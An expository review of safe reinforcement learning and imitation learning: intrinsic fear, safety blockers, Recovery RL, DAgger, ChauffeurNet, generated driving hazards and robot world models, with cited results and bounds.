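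Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the relapse in a simple game, Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1, and each turn moves 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise. The reward for each turn equals the player's position, and going past either end is fatal. To play well, the player only needs to turn back above a certain height. The DQN quickly learned to play well, but with further training it began moving right wherever it was, and fell off. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so a network that has forgotten the fall will tend to keep moving right.

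On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN also kept having catastrophes, at a rate that became constant.

### A separate memory for danger

Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, gives danger its own memory and its own network:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the agent stores the last k states before it in a danger buffer. Earlier states from that episode go into a safe buffer.
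2. A second network, the fear model F, learns to estimate the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within k steps. Half of its training examples come from each buffer, so danger remains half of what it trains on, however rare catastrophes become.
3. The Q-learning target includes a penalty for entering a state that the fear model considers dangerous: y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′). The number λ sets the size of the penalty and increases gradually from zero early in training.

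In Adventure Seeker, the team set λ to 40. Moving into a state with a fear score of 0.5 therefore lowered the target by 20, while the reward for a turn was never more than 1.

A penalty this large could make the agent too timid, but Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the lost reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy is in a danger state at most a fraction ε of the time. If η is a policy's average reward, then

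η(best policy) ≥ η(policy learned with fear) ≥ η(best policy) − λε.

The policy that is best without the penalties would lose at most λε to them. The policy learned with fear is the best one under the penalties, so it must earn at least as much as the first policy does after penalties, and removing the penalties can only raise its reward.

The strength of this guarantee depends on λ. With λ = 0.5, the value used for the Atari games, and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, it could be 0.4, a large part of the maximum reward of 1. The bound also does not limit how many catastrophes the agent will have.

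In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the method worked reliably only when k was large enough. On some runs with a small k, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling, so the team used k = 20.

In the Atari experiments, every lost life counted as a catastrophe. The agents with fear earned more reward than ordinary DQNs in all three games tested. They died less often in Asteroids but about as often in Seaquest. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the agent with fear learned to cross, while the ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed.

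The team also tried a simpler remedy, sampling catastrophes more often when training an ordinary DQN, but it brought no improvement. Keeping bad experience in the training data was therefore not enough in these experiments. The agent also needed to learn which states come before a catastrophe.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another agent that did not learn to avoid a hazard despite repeated exposure. In a small grid world with slippery ground and lava, an agent without a blocker learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. An agent with a blocker had few accidents and reached a high reward early.

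### Removing the blocker from newer agents

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of removing a blocker. Simulated robots had to cross a ten-metre arena without hitting obstacles or one another. During training, a blocker made the smallest change to their proposed actions that would keep all of them safe. The researchers then switched the blocker off and counted the episodes with a collision. They trained the robots in groups of three and also tested them in groups of 16 without further training.

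| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC plus artificial near-collisions | 0% | 13% |
| IQL plus artificial near-collisions | 0% | 7% |
| Artificial near-collisions only | 0% | 2% |

SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of the actions an agent might propose. When a robot proposed to drive into its neighbour, the blocker changed the action and the robot swerved, so SAC could credit the good result to the dangerous proposal. IQL (implicit Q-learning) avoids this mistake by learning only from actions that the robots carried out. Most of the 98.3% therefore seems to come from crediting the wrong action, and much less from a lack of hazards in the data.

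Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the failures that remained with IQL to the lack of hazards in training. The blocker had kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had no practice handling them. This mattered most in a crowd of 16, where near-collisions are common.

To fill the gap, the team generated artificial situations in which robots were about to hit something, computed what the blocker would do in each, and trained the robots to copy it. This method required no crashes, and it eliminated collisions in groups of three and greatly reduced them in groups of 16. The robots also became more cautious. In groups of three, 93.4% of robots trained with IQL and near-collisions reached their goals, compared with 99.9% for IQL alone. Real quadrotor drones were also flown without a blocker in groups of three and five, and they reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

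The simplest SAC robots, unlike the Pong agent, received no penalty when the blocker overrode them. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) combine a blocker during training with rewards for safer behaviour. They report that their agents learn the safety rules well enough to work without the blocker in navigation tasks and on a humanoid robot.

Gadipudi and colleagues tested their own version of this method. With the blocker off, a single robot among four obstacles collided in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots and four obstacles, the rate was between 5% and 67%, depending on how the robots moved and how much they could see. Although Gadipudi and colleagues developed a competing method, their single-robot result supports Yang and colleagues. An agent can learn to do without its blocker when the task is simple and the penalties are well designed.

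*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests, as a compromise, using the blocker early in training and gradually lifting it as the agent's own policy becomes safe. The agent would then get some practice near the hazard, but it would occasionally have accidents.

### The blocker also needs catastrophes

A blocker that learns from examples can run short of hazardous experience too. Saunders and colleagues estimated how long a person would have to watch an agent to collect enough:

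C = t × ρ × N.

C is the total watching time, t is the time the person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of catastrophes the blocker must learn from. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds and N was 120.

| Agent being watched | Observations per catastrophe | Watching time |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 166 | About 4 hours |
| Already good at avoiding catastrophes | 100,000 | About 110 days |

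The 110-day figure assumes that the person never stops to sleep. A well-behaved agent provides very poor training data for its own blocker. An agent that learns faster can make this worse, because it stops attempting catastrophes sooner. In harder games, the first examples may also take a long time to appear. Saunders and colleagues estimate that someone would have to watch for at least a year to cover the ledges in Montezuma's Revenge, where a fall is fatal.

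They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, possibly in a simulator, much as developers of self-driving cars deliberately generate rare hazards. They also suggest letting the person take breaks while the agent is far from danger, but that requires a program that never overlooks a new kind of danger, which may be as hard to build as the blocker itself.

Recent blockers that learn from the agent's own experience have similar difficulties. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a blocker that treats every action as unsafe at first. With one method of estimating risk, the agent almost never left the area around its starting point, so it couldn't gather the data needed to identify safe actions. With two other methods, the agent found its goal along narrow paths. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*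 (2026), a learned blocker for Cart-Pole allowed more failures when its training data no longer included extra failures.

### Learning recovery from recorded violations

A developer can also stage and record some accidents in advance. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used such recordings to train two parts of an agent before it started learning its task.

The first is a safety critic, which estimates the risk that an action will lead to a violation, such as hitting a wall:

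Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, E is the average over what may happen next, and the discount γ makes distant violations count less. The second part is a recovery policy, which picks actions that lower this risk. A separate task policy pursues the goal, but whenever it proposes an action with a risk above a set threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The risk estimate and both policies keep learning as the agent works.

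For the navigation tasks, the team collected violations by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. For a task where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling others, they guided the gripper to the block and added random movements once it was close.

Recovery RL had 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times as many on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. Most of the competing methods also had a safety critic trained on the same recordings, so the advantage comes from how Recovery RL uses the violations.

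In a further test on the block task, the agent did much worse without first training on the recordings. Switching off later updates to the safety critic and recovery policy hurt performance less. The agent needed only about 1,000 recorded steps to do well, although the main experiments used 20,000. The team did not try replacing the recordings with an equal number of safe steps, though a safety critic has little to learn from data without violations.

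Recovery RL would probably not produce a task policy that is safe on its own. When the recovery policy steps in, the task policy trains as if its own proposal had produced the safe result. Thananjeyan and colleagues found this necessary, because otherwise the agent rarely completed the task. But the same kind of false credit made the SAC robots collide once their blocker was off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to train an agent's value estimates on the action carried out. That advice seems right for an agent that will later work without its recovery policy, and less important for one that will always have it.

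Newer work still separates the two policies. *RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy and a backup policy at the same time, so the backup improves as the agent learns. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a large replay buffer specifically to retain unsafe and nearly unsafe steps, citing catastrophic forgetting as a reason. They also let a backup policy, trained to minimise harm, control the agent some of the time, and they add that experience to the buffer.

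In a simple braking task, replacing the backup policy's experience with ordinary experience lowered the share of safe episodes from 100% to an average of 84%, with large differences between runs. In a driving task, the share fell from 100% to 98%. These tests support collecting varied experience near danger, but they did not cover the effect of deleting old unsafe steps.

The largest experiment used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas, which represented people. With a blocker, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of trials, compared with 80.37% without one, and earned 97% as much reward. When the team pushed the robot at the start, it stayed out in 85.45% of trials with the blocker and 21.53% without. The robot with the blocker had learned to fall away from the protected area when it could not keep its balance. A simpler blocker, which treated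 the robot as a single moving point, was nearly as safe, keeping it out in 99.95% of trials without the push and 84.52% with it.

An agent may also learn avoidance from very few examples. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) recorded 38 short approaches to danger and 38 harmless movements in a simulated street, where stepping off the sidewalk ends the episode. They trained a network to recognise the dangerous approaches and penalised the agent for similar behaviour.

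With the penalty's threshold set to medium, the agent survived for an average of 135 of 150 possible steps, compared with 115 without the penalty and 108 with a high threshold. The average reward was close to zero at every setting because the agents hardly ever reached the goal. An agent can survive in this world by staying away from the street and not trying to reach the goal. The examples also had to show movement. When the team used single images of danger instead, the agent received a constant penalty and survived for only 61 steps, because ending the episode early had become its best option.

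### Whether an agent needs the experience at all

This matters less if the blocker stays on permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with a permanent blocker loses nothing by never experiencing a catastrophe.

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the blocker carries out when the agent proposes a in state s. A perfect blocker leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. The agent's reward is then

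r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

An agent that learns the best policy under these rewards and keeps using the same blocker will earn as much in the long run as the best policy that never causes a catastrophe. The team tested this with a simulated car in two tasks. One blocker, which simulated the car's path before allowing each action, prevented every violation in five training runs per task. The car earned at least as much reward as one trained without a blocker.

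The same equation shows why the agent may be dangerous without the blocker. A proposal to drive into a wall earns the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe one. The proof therefore supports never removing the blocker. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which covers robots trained with a similar blocker, also calls it critical to keep the same blocker in training and deployment.

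Permanent blocking also requires that the agent start in a state from which it can stay safe, and that the world keep behaving as it did in training. A hard push can break the first condition, as it did for some of the humanoid robots. The blocker must also be close to perfect. Oh and colleagues trained theirs in a simulator, and a second version, which used a learned estimate of danger instead of simulating the path, let some violations through. The Road Runner blocker seemed reliable for millions of frames before the agent found its weakness. If a blocker fails in use, an agent that has always depended on it may not have learned to act safely without it.

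A blocker need not learn from accidents if engineers know exactly how the system moves. Gadipudi and colleagues could calculate theirs from the robots' positions and speeds. But with 20 robots, the calculation took a third of the time available for each action and needed information from every robot, so they wanted to remove it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a blocker for cases where the rules of motion are unknown. The blocker learns these rules from data, accounts for uncertainty about them, and keeps the agent safe with high confidence during both training and use.

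An agent with a good model of the world could also avoid catastrophes without experiencing them. It might explore only safe situations, learn how its world works, and predict which actions would be disastrous. Saunders and colleagues compare this with how chemists know to avoid certain substances even if no human has ever been exposed to them.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested the best case for this idea by giving robot policies a blocker with an exact simulator. Safety improved in all eight combinations of policy and test, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one, however, the share of safe episodes rose only from 40.4% to 63.4%, leaving more than a third unsafe. One possible reason is that predicting an accident doesn't by itself provide a better action. Most agents would also have to rely on a learned model, which may need examples of failure in its training. The *WMPO* model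 that learned only from expert demonstrations, for instance, could not simulate failures.

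## Self-driving cars and the search for rare hazards

A self-driving car can learn to drive without exploring, by copying recordings of good drivers. These recordings contain very few accidents, so the training data look much as if someone had thoroughly filtered accidents out. Engineers ran into the problems this causes more than thirty years ago.

### Steering back to the middle of the road

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (around 1990), Pomerleau described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and chose among 30 steering directions. The network learned to copy a person's steering in about five minutes, while that person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour.

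Pomerleau saw that because a person keeps the van near the centre of the road, the network never gets an example of steering back from the edge. It needs this skill when it drives alone, because it will sometimes stray to one side.

Software created the missing views by shifting and rotating each camera image to make 14 more. These showed the road as it would look from up to 1.25 metres to either side and at an angle of up to 6 degrees. For each new image, a simple calculation gave the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. This let the network practise recovery without anyone driving badly.

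A second problem was that a long straight road near the end of training made the network forget how to take curves, much as game-playing agents forget hazards they have learned to avoid. Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 training images and let new images replace only old ones with a similar steering direction, so a straight stretch couldn't push out all the images of curves.

ALVINN went on to drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau didn't report how well a network drove when trained without the shifted images, so the paper doesn't show how much they helped. He did describe a failure caused by poor coverage. A network that had learned on a dirt road with a ditch on the right swerved from side to side when it drove the other way, with the ditch on the left.

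### How small errors compound

A little arithmetic shows why drift matters so much. Suppose a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the demonstrations cover. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later action is wrong too. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is roughly tε when that number is small. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is therefore about

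ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that comes to about 5 wrong steps. If the policy can instead get back on course within 3 steps of each mistake, the expected number is about 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. The gap widens quickly as the task gets longer:

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps, no recovery | Wrong steps, recovery within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.6 |
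| 1,000 | 368 | 3 |

At five decisions a second, 1,000 steps is a little over three minutes of driving.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the general result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the total loss of a policy that copies an expert over T steps can exceed the expert's by at most T²ε. The chance of making any mistake is at most Tε, and one mistake can affect at most T steps. The bound for 100 steps is 10, and the example gives about half of that because the first mistake, if there is one, comes halfway through on average.

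Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a second bound that takes recovery into account. Imagine that the learner drives for the first t steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the total cost only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's. Let u be the most that one such wrong action can add to the cost when the expert drives from then on. Each move of the handover then adds at most uε on average, and after T moves the learner is driving the whole way. The extra cost is therefore at most

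uTε.

If an expert can correct any mistake within three steps, u is about 3 and the bound gives the 0.3 in the example, but u could be very large at the edge of a cliff.

In the first bound, ε is the error rate in situations the expert gets into, while in the second it is the error rate in situations the learner gets into. A car that errs once in a thousand steps in the middle of its lane may err far more often with two wheels off the road, and training on recordings of careful driving does little to prevent that.

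### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues therefore proposed collecting data in the places where the learner ends up. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let this policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
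4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. With ordinary imitation, the kart fell about as often no matter how many laps the human expert added. The laps were nearly identical, and none showed how to recover. DAgger received one lap of data per round, about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell. The researchers compared the methods at equal amounts of data, so the difference must come from which situations the data covered.

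In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. A policy trained to copy the expert often got stuck against an obstacle, because the demonstrations included no examples of getting unstuck. More demonstrations didn't help, but later rounds of DAgger did.

DAgger is harder to use with a real car, because a half-trained policy has to be allowed to make mistakes on a road, and an expert who isn't driving has to say what the right steering would have been.

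### Synthetic mistakes in ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) avoided this by generating artificial mistakes, as Pomerleau had done. The system was built at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, and had about 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. A separate perception system turned the sensor data into a simple drawing of the scene from above, which the network used to predict the car's path.

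Imitation alone was not enough, even with that much data. On a narrow street, the network would get stuck behind a parked car or hit it, when it could have steered around it.

The team moved the car at the midpoint of some recorded paths by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the new position that rejoined the original path. They discarded paths too sharply curved to drive but kept those that ran off the road or into other vehicles, because the recordings contained no real collisions.

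They also added penalties for bad outcomes. The collision penalty, for example, is

L = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y),

where the sum runs over all the points of a drawing W points wide and H points high. B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a point, and Obj is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. The penalty grows as the car's predicted position overlaps with somebody else's. Without the altered paths it would soon have stopped having any effect, because a network that follows careful experts closely has no collisions to learn from.

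Imitating a path that ends in a collision, however, conflicts with the penalties. The team therefore gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones. In the final model, they also switched off imitation for a random half of the training examples, leaving only the penalties and some related training signals. This resembles loss masking in language models, which keeps bad text in the model's input without training the model to produce it.

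Bansal and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time and ran each model through 20 simulated situations of each kind.

| Model | Hit the parked car | Recovered from drift |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half | 0% |
| Plus altered paths | About half | 50% |
| Plus penalties | About half | 50% |
| Plus half the weight on imitation | About half | 100% |
| Penalties, with imitation switched off at random | 10% | 100% |

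Adding the altered paths alone raised recovery from none to half. Each test had only 20 situations, so smaller differences would mean little. A shortage of data can hardly explain the improvement, because the first model already had tens of millions of examples. But the altered paths didn't help the model get past the parked car until the team also changed how the network learned from them. Lipton and colleagues similarly found that showing a game-playing agent more catastrophes didn't help until it also learned which states lead to them.

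The team also compared each model's predictions with what human drivers had done in other recordings. This is an open-loop test, meaning the model's choices don't affect what it sees next. The imitation-only model made smaller errors on this test than the final model, although it drove much worse in the closed-loop test, where its own actions moved the car. A developer who relied on the open-loop test would have concluded that the synthetic mistakes did harm.

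### A filter that removes safe driving

Moving a car half a metre to the side produces drift, but not another driver running a red light. Such events are so rare that a developer could record driving for years and capture few of them. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues report that an average American driver crashes about once in 530,000 miles. The resulting difficulty, which they call the "curse of rarity", is that the few informative moments get lost among millions of uneventful ones.

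Their remedy filters out safe experience, the opposite of what a safety filter does. At each step of a simulation, software estimates the chance of a crash within about a second. The method removes the steps where nothing dangerous could happen and joins the rest, so that the reward at the end of an episode is credited directly to the decisions that mattered. Michigan Engineering (2023) describes it as dropping the long spans in which other people behave as expected.

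The networks trained this way controlled the surrounding traffic, not the self-driving car. In one experiment, a network steered the eight cars nearest to the self-driving car and received 20 points if it caused a crash and nothing otherwise. The filter removed 80.5% of complete episodes and 99.3% of all steps. The network learned from the remaining steps but made no progress when trained on the unfiltered data.

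In this experiment only a crash earned points, so uneventful steps added nothing but noise. That wouldn't be true for a policy that also has to keep to its lane and reach its destination. Removing 99.3% of its training would probably ruin its normal driving.

Feng and colleagues wanted aggressive traffic in order to test cars faster. On a simulated two-lane highway with realistic traffic, the car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million tests. With the trained traffic, it crashed in about 3 of every 1,000, some 20,000 times as often. To get back to the real crash rate, they multiplied each crash by

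P(x) / q(x),

the probability of that episode x in normal traffic divided by its probability in the aggressive traffic. A crash that the aggressive traffic makes 20,000 times more likely therefore counts as 1/20,000 of a crash. This estimate needed about 91,000 tests on average to reach the precision that normal traffic would reach in 190 million, so it was roughly 2,100 times faster. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

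These speed-ups apply to testing a finished car. The team suggested that the near misses could also speed up the training of self-driving cars, but left that for future work.

### What Waymo says and what it tests

World models now let companies generate hazards that nobody has recorded or programmed. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The Waymo model produces matching camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with a laser). Engineers can change a scene by describing the change in words, moving other road users, or having the car take a different route from the recorded one. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have picked up.

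Waymo says its cars drive billions of miles in simulation, and that simulating very rare events prepares them for such events on the road. It published no measurements to support this, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also noted that there were no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the generated hazards are mainly for training or for testing. It refers to the system mastering situations in advance, which sounds like training, but also to a more rigorous safety benchmark.

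*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests whether its cars can cope when another road user does something surprising. The hazards come from records of human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own driving, and experts' knowledge of the area where the cars will operate. Waymo compares its cars with a computer model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger, a level of attention no real driver sustains. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake. Waymo requires its cars to do at least as well as this model in each group of similar hazards, so that good results in one group can't offset bad ones in another.

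In 2022, most of these simulations used sensor data that Waymo had recorded on a test track, though the share with artificial sensor data was growing. A later paper with the same title, Kusano (2026), describes a version that runs entirely in simulation. Unlike Feng and colleagues, Waymo doesn't weight the hazards by how often they occur, so the results don't provide an overall crash rate. They also can't show whether training on generated hazards improved the cars, because the test covers only the finished system.

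### Training with and without generated hazards

Two academic studies from late 2026 did make that comparison, on smaller research systems. Both took existing planners, which are networks that turn camera images into a path for the car, and trained them further on generated hazards. Both ran closed-loop tests on NeuroNCAP, a benchmark that rebuilds recorded streets as realistic simulations and adds a vehicle that is stopped in the car's path, coming head-on or approaching from the side.

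In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) first looked at why two planners crashed. In about 96% of the collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle but failed to avoid it. This makes sense if the planners' training data contained almost no examples of drivers braking hard or swerving. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that dangerous interactions take up less than 0.03% of real driving time.

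They then designed 50 hazards for each planner. Making video for every attempt would have taken too long, so they connected a copy of the planner's decision-making layers to a simple map of the vehicles' positions. A search adjusted the other vehicle's acceleration and steering to cause a collision, and kept a varied set of attacks. Another program looked for the safest path out of each hazard, for the planner to copy. The team turned the scenes into video only after these steps.

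They also tested several other kinds of training data, again with 50 scenes each. The table shows collision rates on NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs except in the first row.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from the car's own drift | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Close passes, with no evasive action to copy | 19.1% | 38.8% |
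| Hazards designed for the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Hazards designed for this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Because the budgets were equal, the amount of data can't explain the differences between the lower five rows. Training on recovery from drift, which Pomerleau simulated, helped only a little when the danger came from another vehicle. Training on hazards designed for the planner roughly halved its collision rate. Normal driving hardly suffered. The collision rate on ordinary recordings stayed at about 0.1% or below, and the average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 metres for SparseDrive and barely changed for DiffusionDrive.

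If 50 well-chosen scenes can help this much, a filter that removes equally few might do real damage. But 50 hazards of the wrong kind barely helped DiffusionDrive, so a developer can't judge how much a filter harms robustness just by counting the hazards it removes.

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, created hazards by altering ordinary driving recordings so that a vehicle already in the scene became a threat. They trained planners on 100 of these hazardous scenes and 100 ordinary ones. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, with improvements for all three types of hazard. Another planner, UniAD, improved only from 66.7% to 65.2%, and it got slightly worse at avoiding head-on and side collisions.

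UniAD's result is surprising because its training had worked well by the open-loop measure. On new hazards made with the same method, the gap after three seconds between its path and the safe one fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0. Theocharous and colleagues suspect that SparseDrive benefited more because it chooses from a fixed list of possible paths, to which they had added nine based on the evasive manoeuvres. But adding those paths without further training raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0%.

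Neither study included a planner given the same extra training on ordinary scenes only, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training itself. The collision rates also aren't comparable between the studies, because SparseDrive started at 28.0% in one and 52.7% in the other on nominally the same benchmark.

### Whether invented hazards are realistic

If generated images of hazards contain telltale flaws, a planner could learn to swerve at the flaws and ignore real danger. Both studies are partly protected against this because NeuroNCAP produces its images by a different method from those used to make the training scenes. In Theocharous and colleagues' scenes, the planners also detected more than 95% of the unobstructed inserted vehicles between 5 and 35 metres away.

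Poor images can do harm, though. *OmniSCS* (2026) reports that training on its generated hazards lowered UniAD's collision rate by 9.7%, but that images from other generators can make a planner worse at detecting objects. Theocharous and colleagues set out to add hazards, but still rejected more than a quarter of the 259 scenarios they had selected, partly after looking at them.

The other vehicle's behaviour is harder to get right. A program that scores attacks by how close they come to a collision will favour unrealistic driving. *RCG* (2025) finds this fault in two earlier methods and bases its own hazards on the patterns of real crashes. Seyam and colleagues limited steering and acceleration to realistic values, which makes an attack physically possible but not necessarily likely. NeuroNCAP has much the same bias, since its vehicles are also meant to cause a collision. Each of Seyam and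 colleagues' scenes has a single attacking vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists, and neither study tested its planners on real roads.

Some generated hazards are also impossible to avoid. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Attacks to Curricula* why these make poor training material for reinforcement learning. If the car crashes whatever it does, every action earns the same large penalty, so the policy can't learn which action is better. It may learn to drive too timidly, or training may collapse.

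Mei and colleagues call a hazard solvable if at least one policy could get through it safely. They used direct preference optimisation, the method that Li and colleagues had applied to toxic text, to make a generator favour dangerous but solvable situations. They also matched the situations to the policy's current ability during training. Their policy had fewer collisions than policies trained with earlier methods, in both normal and hostile traffic, and needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps. Seyam and colleagues used a simpler method, discarding any attack that the car couldn't clear by 4 metres after a one-second reaction time. This removed 15% of attacks.

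### How many hazards are too many

A car that trains on too many emergencies might brake for every parked van. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes an extreme case, where a policy that trains on hostile traffic for too long may learn to simply stop. Like earlier work, the project tested saved versions of the policy at intervals and reported the best. In Theocharous and colleagues' study, SparseDrive was safest after two passes through the training data and got worse with further passes. They used the version from the second pass for all their results, so the improvement may look somewhat larger than it would on a fresh test.

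Collision tests can miss this kind of overcaution. Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive to brake as hard as possible in every scripted hazard. It collided in 33.1% of tests, not much more than the 30.8% when it learned the best escape from the same scenes. Stopping usually works when there is one attacker and no cross traffic, but on a busy road it could cause a rear-end collision. A car that stops too readily also makes little progress. Mei and colleagues' measurements are more reassuring about overcaution, because their policy also completed more of its routes.

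Training on synthetic mistakes can also make a car drive too aggressively. ChauffeurNet's final model, which was the best at passing parked cars, tried to pass a slow-moving car in two of 20 situations and grazed the edge of the road.

Developers have used very different proportions of hazardous or artificial examples. In ALVINN's training, 14 of every 15 images were artificial, though these showed mild drift rather than emergencies. ChauffeurNet's altered paths had a tenth of the normal weight. Seyam and colleagues repeated their 50 scenes until those scenes made up 13.6% of the training samples, hundreds of times the share of dangerous moments in real driving. In Theocharous and colleagues' mixture, nearly half the frames came from hazards.

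The last two studies trained SparseDrive and measured its normal driving the same way, starting from an average error of 0.61 metres. The error rose to 0.67 metres when hazards made up 13.6% of the training mixture, and to about 1.09 metres when they made up nearly half. This would fit a larger share of hazards doing more damage to normal driving, but Theocharous and colleagues also changed the planner's list of paths and used a different training schedule. UniAD trained on almost the same mixture and did no worse on ordinary recordings.

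Ross and colleagues found a small sign of the same problem in Super Mario Bros. When the learner acted alone in the early rounds, it filled the data with near-identical moments of Mario stuck in one place. Letting the expert take over some of the time gave more varied data, and the average distance travelled rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. None of these teams varied only the share of hazards, so the best share for a driving policy remains unknown.

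## Robot world models that predict success for actions that fail

Simulators such as the Waymo World Model can put an agent into hazards that nobody has recorded, but the agent learns to respond well only if bad responses also end badly in the simulation. Robots that handle objects increasingly train, plan and are tested inside world models, and most of the recordings used to train these models show successful attempts. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing robot datasets as heavily biased toward successes, with few failures or misses. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers often filter failures out or never collect them. A world model trained on such data may show success whatever the robot does.

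### How a model can ignore the action

Suppose that in every recording of a glass on a counter, the gripper closes around the glass and the glass rises. A model can fit these recordings perfectly by learning that glasses on counters rise, without using the motor commands at all. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, proved a simple version of this. If each situation x in the data comes with only one action π(x), then for any predictor f(x, a) there is another,

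h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

that ignores the action and fits the data equally well. The proof does not mean that a trained network will ignore actions, because similar situations elsewhere in the data may teach it what they do.

Suppose the robot could try two actions. Action A closes the gripper around the glass and succeeds, while action B closes it three centimetres to the left and fails. The table shows three models' estimates of each action's chance of success, with their loss (the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome).

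| Model | Value of A | Value of B | Loss if the data contain only A | Loss if the data contain both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, ignores the action | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.83 |
| Pessimistic, ignores the action | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.83 |
| Tells the actions apart | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

When the data contain only A, the first and third models have the same loss, so training does not favor the better one. If the data also contain B, any model that ignores the action has a loss of at least 1.39, which is the loss from assigning 0.5 to both actions.

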